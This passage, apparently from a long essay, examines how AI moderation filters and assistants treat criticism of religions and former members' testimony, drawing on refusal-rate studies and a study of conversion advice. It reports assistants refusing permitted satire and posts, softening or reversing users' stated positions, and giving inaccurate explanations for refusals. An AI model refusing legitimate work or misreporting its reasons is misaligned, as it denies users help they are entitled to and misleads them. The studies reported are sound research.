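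Suppose the filter detects 90% of the attacks, or 270 posts. If it also flags 10% of the 9,700 permitted posts, or 970, then 78% of its 1,240 flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate is 2%, 194 of its 464 flags are wrong, or 42%.

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many of a forum's posts are attacks. If 3,000 of the 10,000 posts were attacks, the same filter with a 10% false-positive rate would correctly flag 2,700 posts and wrongly flag 700, so only 21% of its flags would be wrong. A platform that tests its filter on a collection full of hate speech may therefore find a much smaller share of wrong flags than members of a support forum will.

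Suppose the platform raises the filter's threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate in the first forum to 2% but also lowers the share of attacks detected to 60%. The filter would then miss 120 attacks instead of 30, and just over half of its flags would still be wrong.

If moderators review flagged posts before the platform acts, they can clear all 970 false positives, but they have to read every flagged post to find 270 attacks. If the platform hides posts first, 970 permitted posts disappear until someone restores them, including some whose writers may have needed a reply that night.

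### Filters that read a written policy

Some newer filters apply a policy that the platform writes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, which makes open-source moderation tools, describes one of them. The platform gives the model the policy and the post. The model reasons about how the rules apply and returns a decision. If the platform asks, it also returns the rule it relied on and a short explanation. The platform can change the policy without retraining the model.

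This could fix several of the errors above. A platform could write that reporting a threat against oneself is allowed, that the policy protects Muslims but not Islam, and that accusations against elders are not attacks on all Witnesses. The guide recommends including short examples from both sides of the line and sending ambiguous cases to a person. If the filter still flagged the woman's post, its explanation might show a moderator that it had attributed the brother's words to her.

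But these filters are slower and more expensive. OpenAI first uses small, cheap models to pick out posts that may matter, and sends only those to the slower filter. This suits testimony well, because a post flagged by the first model gets a second reading. The guide also warns that an older kind of filter, trained on thousands of examples, will probably do better at a given task. For testimony, someone would first have to collect and label those examples.

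A clearly written exception may not work as intended either. Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma, a Google model that takes a policy along with each post, a policy allowing reclaimed slurs. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's results improved greatly, but the researchers attributed this to lower scores overall, not to more accurate interpretation of the posts. An exception for testimony might likewise let through more real attacks. Chance and Chang suggest leaving decisions that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers.

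A platform could also give the model the forum's name and the writer's earlier posts. These might show that the woman has been writing about her family for a year, which would make her account more believable but would not prove that she was ever a Muslim. If the platform kept a record that she had left Islam, that record could endanger her in a country like Egypt.

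## Do AI assistants refuse to criticise religions?

AI assistants have sometimes refused to criticise or mock a religion, and several users have complained that ChatGPT protects Islam more than other faiths. Larger studies suggest that assistants have become more willing to handle controversial requests since 2024. But those studies mostly tested politics, and the one with a large set of statements about religion did not include requests for essays or testimony.

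### Complaints about ChatGPT and Islam

In March 2023 The Freethinker, a British secularist magazine, accused ChatGPT of "an artificially programmed reverence" for Islam. ChatGPT pointed out discrepancies when the magazine's writer asked about errors in the Bible, but answered the same question about the Quran with disclaimers about "differing opinions". It readily confirmed that Hinduism has a caste system but called the question of whether Islam is sexist or allows child marriage "a complex one".

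Some of these comparisons are unfair. Deciding whether Islam is sexist requires a judgement, unlike the factual question of whether a caste system exists. A better test would have asked whether Hinduism is sexist too. The questions about the Bible and the Quran match more closely, but scholars have published far more on discrepancies in the Bible, so ChatGPT had more to draw on.

The article also found that ChatGPT treated groups within Islam differently. ChatGPT described Abu Bakr, the first caliph, with acceptance or praise, although Shia Muslims don't consider his rule legitimate. But it called the Shia belief that Ali was the first imam a "matter of controversy". When the writer asked whether Ahmadis, a persecuted minority, should have the right to identify as Muslims, ChatGPT replied that the issue was complex. If the pattern was real, it disadvantaged minority believers as well as people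 who had left the religion. The article gives no counts or full prompts, so readers can't repeat the comparison.

Later that year Jerry Coyne, a retired biologist at the University of Chicago, asked ChatGPT for jokes about different groups. It told jokes about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists, but refused to joke about Muslims even after he rephrased the request several times, according to The College Fix's *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won't produce jokes about Muslims*. It also refused to joke about Mormons, which the headline leaves out. This second refusal weakens the claim that ChatGPT was shielding only Islam.

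Coyne returned to the subject in July 2026 on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. *The "progressive" biases of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes at length an anonymous critic of Islam, whom Coyne assumes to be a woman and does not present as a former Muslim. She wrote that ChatGPT had refused to help her write about grooming gangs in England and Germany, and that it would satirise Jesus, Moses or Scientology but not Muhammad. She also complained of softened answers, saying that when she pressed it on human rights abuses in Muslim countries, it wrote one careful paragraph and then turned to the failings of conservative Christians and Jews.

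A former Muslim who wanted to write about her own upbringing would have good reason to resent that change of subject. But some of the critic's questions contained hostile assumptions. One, in her paraphrase, was about a belief in Islamic superiority that "allows them to rape and terrorize the disbelievers". An assistant that challenged this premise was defending believers against a generalisation rather than protecting a doctrine.

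Coyne tested her complaint by asking ChatGPT and Grok about the connection between Islam and Britain's grooming gangs. He judged ChatGPT's answer far more hedged than Grok's and readier to excuse religion. Some hedging was appropriate, because a 2025 audit for the British government found that men of Pakistani heritage were over-represented among suspects in three police areas, but that ethnicity data were missing for about two-thirds of suspects nationally. A reader who had used several chatbots to write about Islam commented that they had met pushback over Sikhism instead.

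### What can a single refusal show?

A screenshot of a refusal shows that an assistant refused once, but not how often it would refuse. Assistants generate their answers partly at random, so they may respond differently to the same prompt.

Suppose ChatGPT refused a third of all requests for religious jokes, whatever the religion. Someone who asked once about each of six groups would have a 91% chance of getting jokes about some groups and refusals about others, and could easily mistake this for favouritism. Coyne's repeated attempts make chance a less likely explanation for the missing Muslim jokes. But if he made them all in one conversation, the first refusal may have influenced the later ones, since a model processes the earlier messages before each new answer.

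Published complaints can't show how often AI assistants refuse to criticise religions, because people seldom write articles about requests that went well. OpenAI has also replaced the models behind the 2023 complaints several times. The complaints are most useful as a guide to what researchers should test, such as satire of founders and questions about errors in scripture.

### Tests of controversial requests

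The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ran one of the first systematic tests. Its *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) covered six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers asked for what they called "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial speech that may hurt members of a community but that human rights law does not recognise as incitement. They requested the main arguments for a disputed claim, as well as Facebook posts for and against it.

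According to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts they were given and were often willing to argue only one side. One prompt concerned the claim that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. This claim is about a group's influence, so the answers are weak evidence of whether a chatbot would help a former Protestant attack a doctrine.

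Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on eight newer models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. They gave each model the same 64 prompts, 24 asking for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. The table shows the share each model answered.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
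| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

All three companies that appear in both tests had models that answered a larger share of the prompts in the later one. Anthropic's model went from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91%, and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The later test included new prompts, so the comparison is not exact.

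The most important result for former members may be that Claude supplied every argument the researchers requested but only 58% of the posts. If Claude treated religion the same way, it could give a former Scientologist a list of objections to Scientology but refuse to write a post for her to publish.

The results don't show whether an AI assistant would refuse to criticise a religion. The researchers' example topics include colonialism, transgender athletes, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Taiwan and the origin of COVID-19, but no criticism of a religion. Some of the other prompts may have concerned religion.

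Their counting method could also miss softened answers. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but as an acceptance if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments. An essay on shunning that ended with an unrequested defence of the Jehovah's Witnesses would therefore have counted as an acceptance. They also submitted each prompt only once, in English, and did not test longer conversations.

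Greene and Shapiro (2025) looked for softened answers more directly in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*. They used software to turn news headlines into opinion questions, asked models for social media posts on both sides, and had GPT-4o check which side each post took. They found no outright refusals. But when they asked for posts that answered "no" to questions on 19 issues, both GPT and DeepSeek wrote posts that answered "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for a "yes", GPT wrote posts that answered "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

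A complete reversal is at least easy to notice. The researchers did not measure subtler changes, such as a post that keeps the user's position but drops the accusation that supports it.

The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarises both 2025 studies, concluded that outright refusal had become rare. This conclusion fits Greene and Shapiro's results better than those in the table, where GPT-5 failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts and Claude with more than a quarter.

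### A study that included religion

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. The researchers compiled 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, translated them into 13 languages and sent a selection to the models. They accessed the models that run online through connections in up to 12 countries.

The collection contained 228 items about religion. Refusals and softened answers made up 13.29% of the models' replies to these items, the lowest rate of the five categories. The rate was 17.10% for politics, 42.46% for sexuality, 52.81% for hate speech and 69.97% for a mixed category that included requests for dangerous instructions.

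Few of the items resembled what critics of religion would write, so the result gives them only limited reassurance. China accounted for 53 of the 228 items, Egypt for four and Saudi Arabia for three. The one published example about the United States might come from a Scientologist defending Scientology. The speaker complains that the country has no real freedom of religion because non-traditional religions have such a bad name there.

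The task was different too. The researchers told each model to respond to a statement, so it could discuss the statement without writing anything on the user's behalf. They also defined softening broadly. When a model disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and called for respect, they counted the reply as softened, though many people would call it a good answer.

The rates also depend on which classifier is used. The one the researchers trained detected softening in about 54% of replies across all categories, while Gemini and ChatGPT, also used as classifiers, detected it in about 16% and 17%. Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications and found the researchers' own classifier right 91% of the time. The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

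The researchers classed statements such as "I hate Jews" as hate speech. The large gap between the hate speech and religion categories might mean that models distinguish attacks on people from statements about belief, as most companies' rules do. But the researchers did not match the two sets for tone, so the hate speech may have triggered more caution just because it was more abusive.

Models sometimes differed widely. On items about religion in China, DeepSeek's online service refused or softened 41.4% of its replies, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate also varied by language. Across all categories, it was 33.84% in Zulu and 22.44% in Portuguese, so a former member who writes in her first language may get a different response from one who writes in English.

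### Could blasphemy laws have an effect abroad?

A blasphemy law in one country could in theory affect what assistants will write for people in another. The best evidence is about political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 with requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

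When the researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. In one example from Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one criticising Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where Thai and Saudi law do not apply.

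The gap appeared only when the researchers asked for critical material. When they asked for the model's opinion of a leader or government, it refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries.

The Oversight Board did not test religion. Blasphemy laws could have a similar effect because they also punish criticism of something the state protects. Where people go to prison for mocking a prophet, they publish less mockery, and much of the writing about it covers arrests and violence. A model trained on such text may learn to associate requests for mockery with danger. Companies may also want to avoid trouble in countries where they do business. An assistant could then be less likely to help a former Muslim in Canada because of laws in other countries.

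This comparison has two problems. First, the models refused more requests about Taiwan than about any other permissive place, so something besides speech laws must affect refusals. Second, a religion doesn't belong to one country as a king does. Islam, for instance, is practised both in Pakistan, which has a blasphemy law, and in England, which doesn't. Researchers could examine this by asking the models for the same criticism of Islam as practised in Pakistan, Indonesia and England.

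### Why might an assistant refuse?

The Freethinker blamed ChatGPT's deference to Islam mainly on its training data. It argued that Hindus had criticised caste, and Christians the Bible, extensively online, while blasphemy laws and accusations of Islamophobia had discouraged Muslims from similar criticism of Islam. As a result, it said, harsh criticism of Islam appeared mostly on anti-Muslim forums, which OpenAI had probably flagged during training.

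This could explain some of ChatGPT's tone. The magazine noticed that it sometimes added "peace be upon him" after Muhammad's name, most likely because Muslim writers do so constantly. But scarce data is a weaker explanation for refusals. A model with little material to learn from should produce a thin or clumsy essay rather than refuse. Coyne similarly noted that jokes about Muslims do exist online. Former Muslims have also written a lot of criticism, at least in English, with many thousands of comments on Reddit alone.

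Post-training is a more likely cause of refusals. During it, people or other models score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the raters marked down jokes about Muhammad more often than jokes about Jesus, the model could learn to be cautious about Islam even if nobody wrote such a rule. The raters might have had a decent motive, such as concern for Muslims who face abuse.

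Companies have also reduced refusals deliberately. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Meta's statement that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. Such a rapid change suggests that refusal rates depend on developers' choices, although the newer model may also have had new training data.

In a related argument, Greene and Shapiro thought it unlikely that large commercial models had very different training data, and concluded that companies' design choices had a significant effect on the answers. That reasonably explains differences between companies, but not why one model might treat two religions differently, because every company's data could contain the same imbalance. The assumption about training data is also hard to check, since none of the eight companies in the 2025 comparison disclosed theirs.

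The anonymous critic quoted by Why Evolution Is True offered another explanation, that Gulf governments have paid for ChatGPT's view of Islam. MGX, an Emirati investment firm, did invest in OpenAI in 2024. That gives OpenAI a possible motive, but the critic offered no evidence that any investor had influenced how the company trained its models. ChatGPT also already seemed cautious about Islam in 2023, the year before MGX invested.

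Some assistants use separate programs to filter requests before the model answers or answers before the user sees them. DeepSeek's online service may have added restrictions of this kind. When Lipphardt and colleagues ran the downloadable version on their own computers, it refused or softened about 24% of its replies on religion in China, compared with 41.4% for the online service. But the downloaded model was still fairly restrictive, which filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain.

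Filters don't explain the political results well. The Oversight Board's researchers switched off the optional content filters on the cloud services they used and still found a large gap between restrictive and permissive countries.

A company could also adjust its assistant to the law where the user lives. Location affected some of the replies that Lipphardt's team collected, but local law does not easily explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or softened more than half of its replies about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. If the model had been applying German law, the rate should have been highest in Germany.

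#### The assistant's own explanation

An assistant's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of what caused it. The model generates the explanation in much the same way as any other text, so it can sound plausible without being accurate.

In the Oversight Board report, Claude Sonnet 4 declined four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president and said that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it produced the flyer every time the researchers named Donald Trump or King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king. This may be because its training data linked the king with those laws, and it does not show that Google had told the model to obey them.

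ChatGPT likewise told Coyne that it avoided jokes that might perpetuate stereotypes or cause offence, although it had told him jokes about Jews. A former Muslim who is told that an assistant never criticises religions can test this by making the same request about Christianity or Scientology.

### Assistants for one faith or one country

Some assistants openly serve a single religion. Magisterium AI, for example, draws its answers from Catholic Church documents. A user who asks it for the best case against the papacy should expect a Catholic reply, as she would from a Catholic publisher. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept strict controls on specialised chatbots because people use them for narrow purposes. The same reasoning applies to religious chatbots if they are open about their purpose and users can choose other assistants. A reformer might prefer a religious chatbot if it helped her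 find church teachings that supported her argument.

China requires AI systems to conform to "socialist core values", according to The Future of Free Speech. In the 2025 test, only the two Chinese models refused requests for arguments. All their refusals concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people.

When Lipphardt and colleagues asked the Chinese model Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, its answer was that the government had always pursued a policy of religious freedom. In this case the assistant fails believers. A Uyghur in exile who wanted help with testimony about detention might have as much trouble as a former Muslim who wanted to criticise Islam.

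### The missing experiment

None of these results shows whether an assistant treats a former member's criticism differently from an outsider's. A researcher could test this by submitting the same criticism many times, changing only the author's background and the religion. The criticism might read, "The leaders of this congregation knew about the abuse and told the parents to keep quiet." A separate sentence would describe the author, so the accusation's wording would stay the same.

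The author could identify herself as a former member, a reformer who has stayed, a member of a rival religion or someone who has never been religious, or she could say nothing about herself. The religions should include Islam, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Jehovah's Witnesses, Scientology and Catholicism. An invented religion would provide a baseline, because it has no reputation, blasphemy laws or jokes for a model to have learned.

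The experiment should use accusations that could be true of a local group in any of the religions. Islam, for example, has no central shunning policy, so an assistant that questioned a claim that it had one, but accepted the same claim about Jehovah's Witnesses, might just be checking the facts.

It should also vary the target (a doctrine, an institution, a leader or believers in general) and the task (listing arguments, editing testimony or writing a post). Five backgrounds, six religions, four targets and three tasks make 360 combinations. Twenty replies to each would be 7,200 per model, or 72,000 for ten models. Lipphardt's team collected almost ten times as many replies for about €5,100, so cost should not be a serious obstacle.

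The twenty replies should come from new conversations and use several wordings of the request, because a single wording might affect the replies in an unusual way. For each religion, a model would then give 240 replies to former members and 240 to outsiders. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two refusal rates would be at most nine percentage points.

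As well as refusals, raters should record whether the assistant kept the accusation, whether it narrowed it and whether it added a defence of the religion. The researcher should hide the religion's name from the raters where possible, and recruit both believers and former members as raters, since they may disagree about what counts as softening.

The requests should include some that an assistant ought to refuse from anyone, such as a post calling for believers to be driven out of the country. Otherwise, an assistant that wrote whatever users asked for would get the best score. These requests would also test whether falsely claiming to be a former member could persuade an assistant to write hate speech.

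If a model refused to criticise Islam more often than the other religions, whatever the author's background, the religion itself would be the likely reason. If it refused less often when the author said she had left the religion, it would be giving her experience some weight. If it refused more often, perhaps because it treated her history as a sign of a grudge, she would be more likely to get help if she didn't mention having left.

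The same experiment could help identify the cause. A researcher could run it on an open model before and after post-training, and with and without an added filter. If the difference between religions appeared only after post-training, a shortage of insider criticism in the original training data would be an unlikely explanation.

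## Do assistants treat leaving every religion alike?

No one seems to have tested whether assistants treat leaving every religion alike, but a related study from May 2026 tested how they advise people who are thinking of changing religion. All 20 models encouraged some changes more than others. They gave the least encouragement to people who wanted to become Jehovah's Witnesses, and some of the models' warnings relied on what former members say.

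### 3,640 pieces of advice

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, compared 14 categories: Catholics, evangelical and mainline Protestants, Sunni and Shia Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. In each request, the researchers posed as someone who had belonged to one category all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted to know what the model thought. The requests covered every pair of categories in both directions, 182 in all, and 20 models answered each one, giving 3,640 replies. The requests included no other details about the user, such as her country or how her family might react.

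GPT-5.4 then scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). As a check, six people scored 28 of the replies. Agreement between their average scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the scores were within one point of each other in 88% of comparisons.

The check has some weaknesses. The raters came from the researchers' own group, and neither they nor GPT-5.4 were blinded to the study's purpose, which was to detect bias. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models, so it rated its own replies. Its ratings differed from the human ones mainly on replies that suggested combining two religions. The human raters classed these as encouraging because the user would take up new beliefs, while GPT-5.4 tended to class them as discouraging because the user would keep the old ones.

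### Joining scores and leaving scores

Grok 4.20's replies show why the researchers asked about every pair of religions in both directions. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism not to rush and warned against "spiritual tourism", a reply that scored 2. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace", which scored 7.

A religion's joining score, J, is the average score of the replies to people who want to join it. Its leaving score, L, is the average for people who want to leave it. Grok's score of 2 therefore counts towards L for Catholicism and J for Buddhism. The researchers call J minus L, averaged over the models, a religion's directional preference. If it is positive, the models encouraged joining the religion more than leaving it.

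Suppose a model gives these scores for moves between three invented religions:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 5 | 2 |
| From B | 5 | – | 2 |
| From C | 6 | 6 | – |

Religion C has a J of 2 and an L of 6, so its preference is −4. A and B each have a J of 5.5 and an L of 3.5, so theirs is +2. The model's asymmetry is the average of these differences, ignoring their signs, which is (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 2.7. An asymmetry of zero would mean the model encouraged joining and leaving equally for every religion.

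A and B look favoured in this example because the model discourages people from leaving them for C, even though it treats moves between A and B identically. Since each reply counts once towards joining and once towards leaving, the preferences in such a design always add up to zero, so a very low score for one religion raises the others. The effect is modest with 14 categories. If a model gave every move to the Witnesses a 1 instead of a 4, the leaving score of each other category would fall by about 0.23.

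### Which changes did the models encourage?

All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. In a statistical analysis, the odds that they would encourage leaving were 58% higher for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that they would encourage joining were 67% lower. A simple count of replies shows a wider gap. According to Premier Christian News' *Study finds AI shows bias in religious responses*, 61% of replies about becoming a Catholic were at least cautiously positive, compared with 3.1% of replies about becoming a Witness. There were 260 replies about joining each religion, so 3.1% is about eight replies.

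The models' preferences for atheism and agnosticism were also negative, but for a different reason. The models tended to encourage people to become atheists or agnostics, but they encouraged people even more to leave atheism or agnosticism. Agnosticism had the highest share of positive replies of any destination, at 70%. A person leaving religion altogether would therefore usually have received some encouragement.

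For both Muslim categories, the models on average encouraged joining and leaving about equally. But only 32% of replies about becoming a Sunni Muslim were positive, against 45% across all destinations, so the models were probably also less encouraging than usual about leaving Islam. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reported that the models differed, with OpenAI's GPT models favouring Muslims and Grok disfavouring them. The GPT result fits complaints that ChatGPT protects Islam, but GPT also favoured Catholics, Protestants and Jews.

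Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven, and for every religion, more than a fifth of its replies were strongly encouraging or discouraging. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) named Anthropic's and Meta's models as the least biased. However, a model that discourages everyone equally has an asymmetry of zero, so a person who wants support in leaving may not benefit from a less biased model.

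#### Latter-day Saints

The models "somewhat disfavored" Latter-day Saints overall, according to Religion News Service, but the replies in the study's appendices vary widely. When an agnostic felt drawn to the church, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply, which scored 3, raised tithing, the history of polygamy, the archaeology of the Book of Mormon and the social difficulties of leaving later. It also recommended talking to devoted members and to "thoughtful former members". DeepSeek v3.1's reply to the same request, which scored 7, was written as if by a Latter-day Saint ("we believe in continuing revelation") and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be at work.

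DeepSeek was less encouraging to a Latter-day Saint drawn to Buddhism, suggesting that the user could learn from Buddhism without necessarily giving up the church. GPT-5.4 scored this reply 2, but the human raters gave it an average of 3.5, close to the neutral score of 4. A reply about leaving for Sikhism got a 3 from GPT-5.4 and an average of 3.8 from the raters. A few examples can't establish how DeepSeek treats Latter-day Saints in general, and in these two, GPT-5.4's scores made the model look more opposed to leaving than the human raters' scores did.

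### A warning based on former members' accounts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote some of the harshest replies in the appendices, all on the subject of joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. In one, it told a lifelong Jew that the organisation had made failed predictions about 1914, 1925 and 1975, controlled its members' access to information and practised shunning. It asked whether the user had talked to former Witnesses, and added that "former members consistently report high psychological costs of leaving". GPT-5.4 scored the reply 1, and the human raters gave it an average of 1.2.

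This reply might surprise former Witnesses who fear that AI will silence them. The user had not asked about former members, yet Claude passed on their criticism and gave it considerable weight. An assistant with millions of users can spread such testimony much further than most memoirs or support forums.

A Witness could fairly object to parts of the reply. "Consistently" is a strong word, given that researchers often find former members through support groups or interview only a few. The reply names no study or person, so the user can't check the claim. It also presents 1975 as a failed prophecy like the others, although the organisation's literature encouraged hopes for that year without quite promising that the end would come. The least defensible line is the prediction that believers would see the user's Jewish background as "essentially worthless", because it attributes contempt to them,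 whereas the warning about shunning describes a policy.

GPT-5.4 handled testimony better when a Protestant was thinking of joining the Witnesses. It recommended the Witnesses' own literature, Christian critiques, neutral academic overviews and testimonies from former members, "both fair and hostile", so the user could compare them. But when a Protestant was drawn to Orthodox Christianity, GPT-5.4 recommended attending services, speaking to a priest and reading two books by an Orthodox bishop. It offered to list Protestant objections but did not mention people who had left the Orthodox Church, though an enquirer might learn as much from their testimony.

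Llama 4 Maverick's reply to a Sunni Muslim drawn towards atheism carries a different risk. It suggested discussing the matter with "a trusted individual or a religious scholar", which in Egypt could expose the user to the police. GPT-5.4 scored the reply 3 and the human raters gave it an average of 3.5, so it looks almost harmless, but the scale measures encouragement, not safety. The same model advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to consider prayer, scripture and a talk with spiritual leaders, which might be unwelcome but would rarely be dangerous.

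### Is uneven advice biased?

Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the asymmetries they found amount to bias. Religions differ in how readily they accept converts, how much they demand of members and what happens to people who leave, so giving identical advice about them would sometimes mean omitting important facts or stating false ones. A warning about shunning gives a prospective Jehovah's Witness information she needs, but it would mislead someone who wanted to become an Anglican.

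The losses that come with leaving don't explain the whole pattern, though. They are a reason to be careful about joining the Witnesses, but also about leaving, since a lifelong Witness may lose her parents. If the models were responding mainly to these losses, they should have been cautious about both, yet they strongly supported leaving. Perhaps they gave more weight to the harms of staying, or perhaps their training data contained more from people who were glad to have left than from people who regretted it.

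In a smaller test, the researchers varied the wording with three models and four categories, including Witnesses. One version added that the user's family would support any choice. If the risk of losing relatives had mainly shaped the replies, this addition should have changed them a lot, at least for users leaving the Witnesses. The scores changed somewhat, but the categories kept roughly the same positions.

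David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University who leads the wider project, is less cautious than the paper. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with religion and science, he called the unevenness "a form of bias" and said the aim should be no bias at all. He suspected that models had absorbed negative online commentary about the Witnesses and that nobody had corrected it, whereas companies had worked to reduce hostility to Jews and Muslims. All 20 models agreed about the Witnesses, which supports his view that the cause is training data, since companies train on much of the same text. The paper also gives post-training a large role, because the models disagreed so much about other religions.

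Negative commentary about a religion is sometimes true, and some of it about Jehovah's Witnesses is testimony from former members. A company that trained its assistant to sound equally positive about every religion might teach it to leave that testimony out. The company could instead make the assistant's advice more even by training it to suggest that anyone considering a religion talk to both current and former members.

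The study also provides little evidence about refusal. Its simulated users asked for the models' thoughts, never for an essay or a post. An assistant that warns an enquirer about the Witnesses might still refuse to help a former Witness publish the same criticisms. None of the simulated users said they had already left a religion or wanted to reform one from within.

### Who does the measuring?

The study is part of the work of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), whose members come from Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). According to Sinai and Synapses, the idea came from the Latter-day Saint church. *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026), in the church-owned Deseret News, reported that Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, had announced the consortium. The conversion study's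 six authors all work for Brigham Young University or the B. H. Roberts Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes material on Latter-day Saint history and helped fund the research.

These connections don't make the results wrong. The researchers published their prompt, their formulas and many of the replies. Their most striking finding concerns a religion with no university in the consortium. They also reported a bias in favour of Catholicism, which has a university in the consortium.

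CEFE-AI's choice of questions could put critics at a disadvantage, even though the consortium described itself in slides for a July 2026 webinar as "not a tool to force belief or silence critics" (CEFE-AI, 2026). In the slides, it asks the audience what AI gets wrong about "your faith", but does not ask former members what AI gets wrong about the religion they left. Deseret News reported that the consortium was consulting religious leaders about the answers each tradition wants AI to get right. Reformers may disagree with their leaders about those answers.

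A benchmark's answer key matters most on questions of history. Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and Benchmarks*, reported that Wingate compared a benchmark to a college exam and described a test of some 1,300 questions about the Latter-day Saint tradition. Such a test can catch errors, including false claims by hostile writers. But if the key accepted only the defenders' view on disputes like those in Jeremy Runnells' letter about the church's founder, a model would lose points for stating the critics' case.

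Wingate also suggested testing whether a model that knows a user is a Buddhist would help that person "to be the best Buddhist you can be". Many believers would welcome such help, but a user who has told an assistant that she is a Jehovah's Witness may want help leaving the religion.

#### Religion in everyday advice

The consortium also found that assistants seldom mention religion when people ask for advice about their lives. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues asked 27 models 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. A reply earned full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and only about 8% did. The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans. According to Axios, respondents expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic.

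The gap comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' replies differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, not a reply from a chatbot. The scoring looks doubtful in places. The paper presents one reply as containing no religion, though the reply suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". Another reply only gives the age of the universe, and the paper treats this as an omission because the reply does not mention creation stories.

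How companies respond to this finding matters to former members. A woman grieving because her Jehovah's Witness parents have cut her off may not want an assistant to suggest prayer or a talk with an elder. Wingate and colleagues propose that an assistant could ask whether a user wants a religious perspective, and she could say no. But if a company rewarded its model for every mention of religion, as the benchmark does, the model might add comforting remarks about faith to former members' testimony even when they hadn't asked for them.

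Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that the consortium had not yet approached AI companies with the studies, although it had given Anthropic some feedback on Claude's constitution. Secular groups and organisations of former members appear to have published no response to the studies. Press coverage has sometimes oversimplified the findings. Vigliarolo's (2026) headline, *AIs don't like religion*, fits the omission study better than the conversion study, in which atheism came second to last.

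The Sinai and Synapses interviewer, DZ Kalman, asked whether an assistant should treat Scientology like other religions when many Americans consider it a cult. Wingate replied that an assistant should be able to present Scientology from Scientology's own perspective while acknowledging the controversy. Such an answer could include former Scientologists' accounts. The conversion study did not include Scientology among its 14 categories.

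## How reliable are former members' accounts?

When Claude warned a Jewish user about the Jehovah's Witnesses, it relied partly on what former members "consistently report". Sociologists have argued since the late 1970s about how much weight such reports deserve. Courts and inquiries have sometimes checked former members' specific allegations and found the former members more truthful than the people who testified for the religion. But the people who publish accounts are probably a small and unrepresentative share of those who leave, so their accounts are much weaker evidence of what is typical than of specific events.

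### Why sociologists became sceptical

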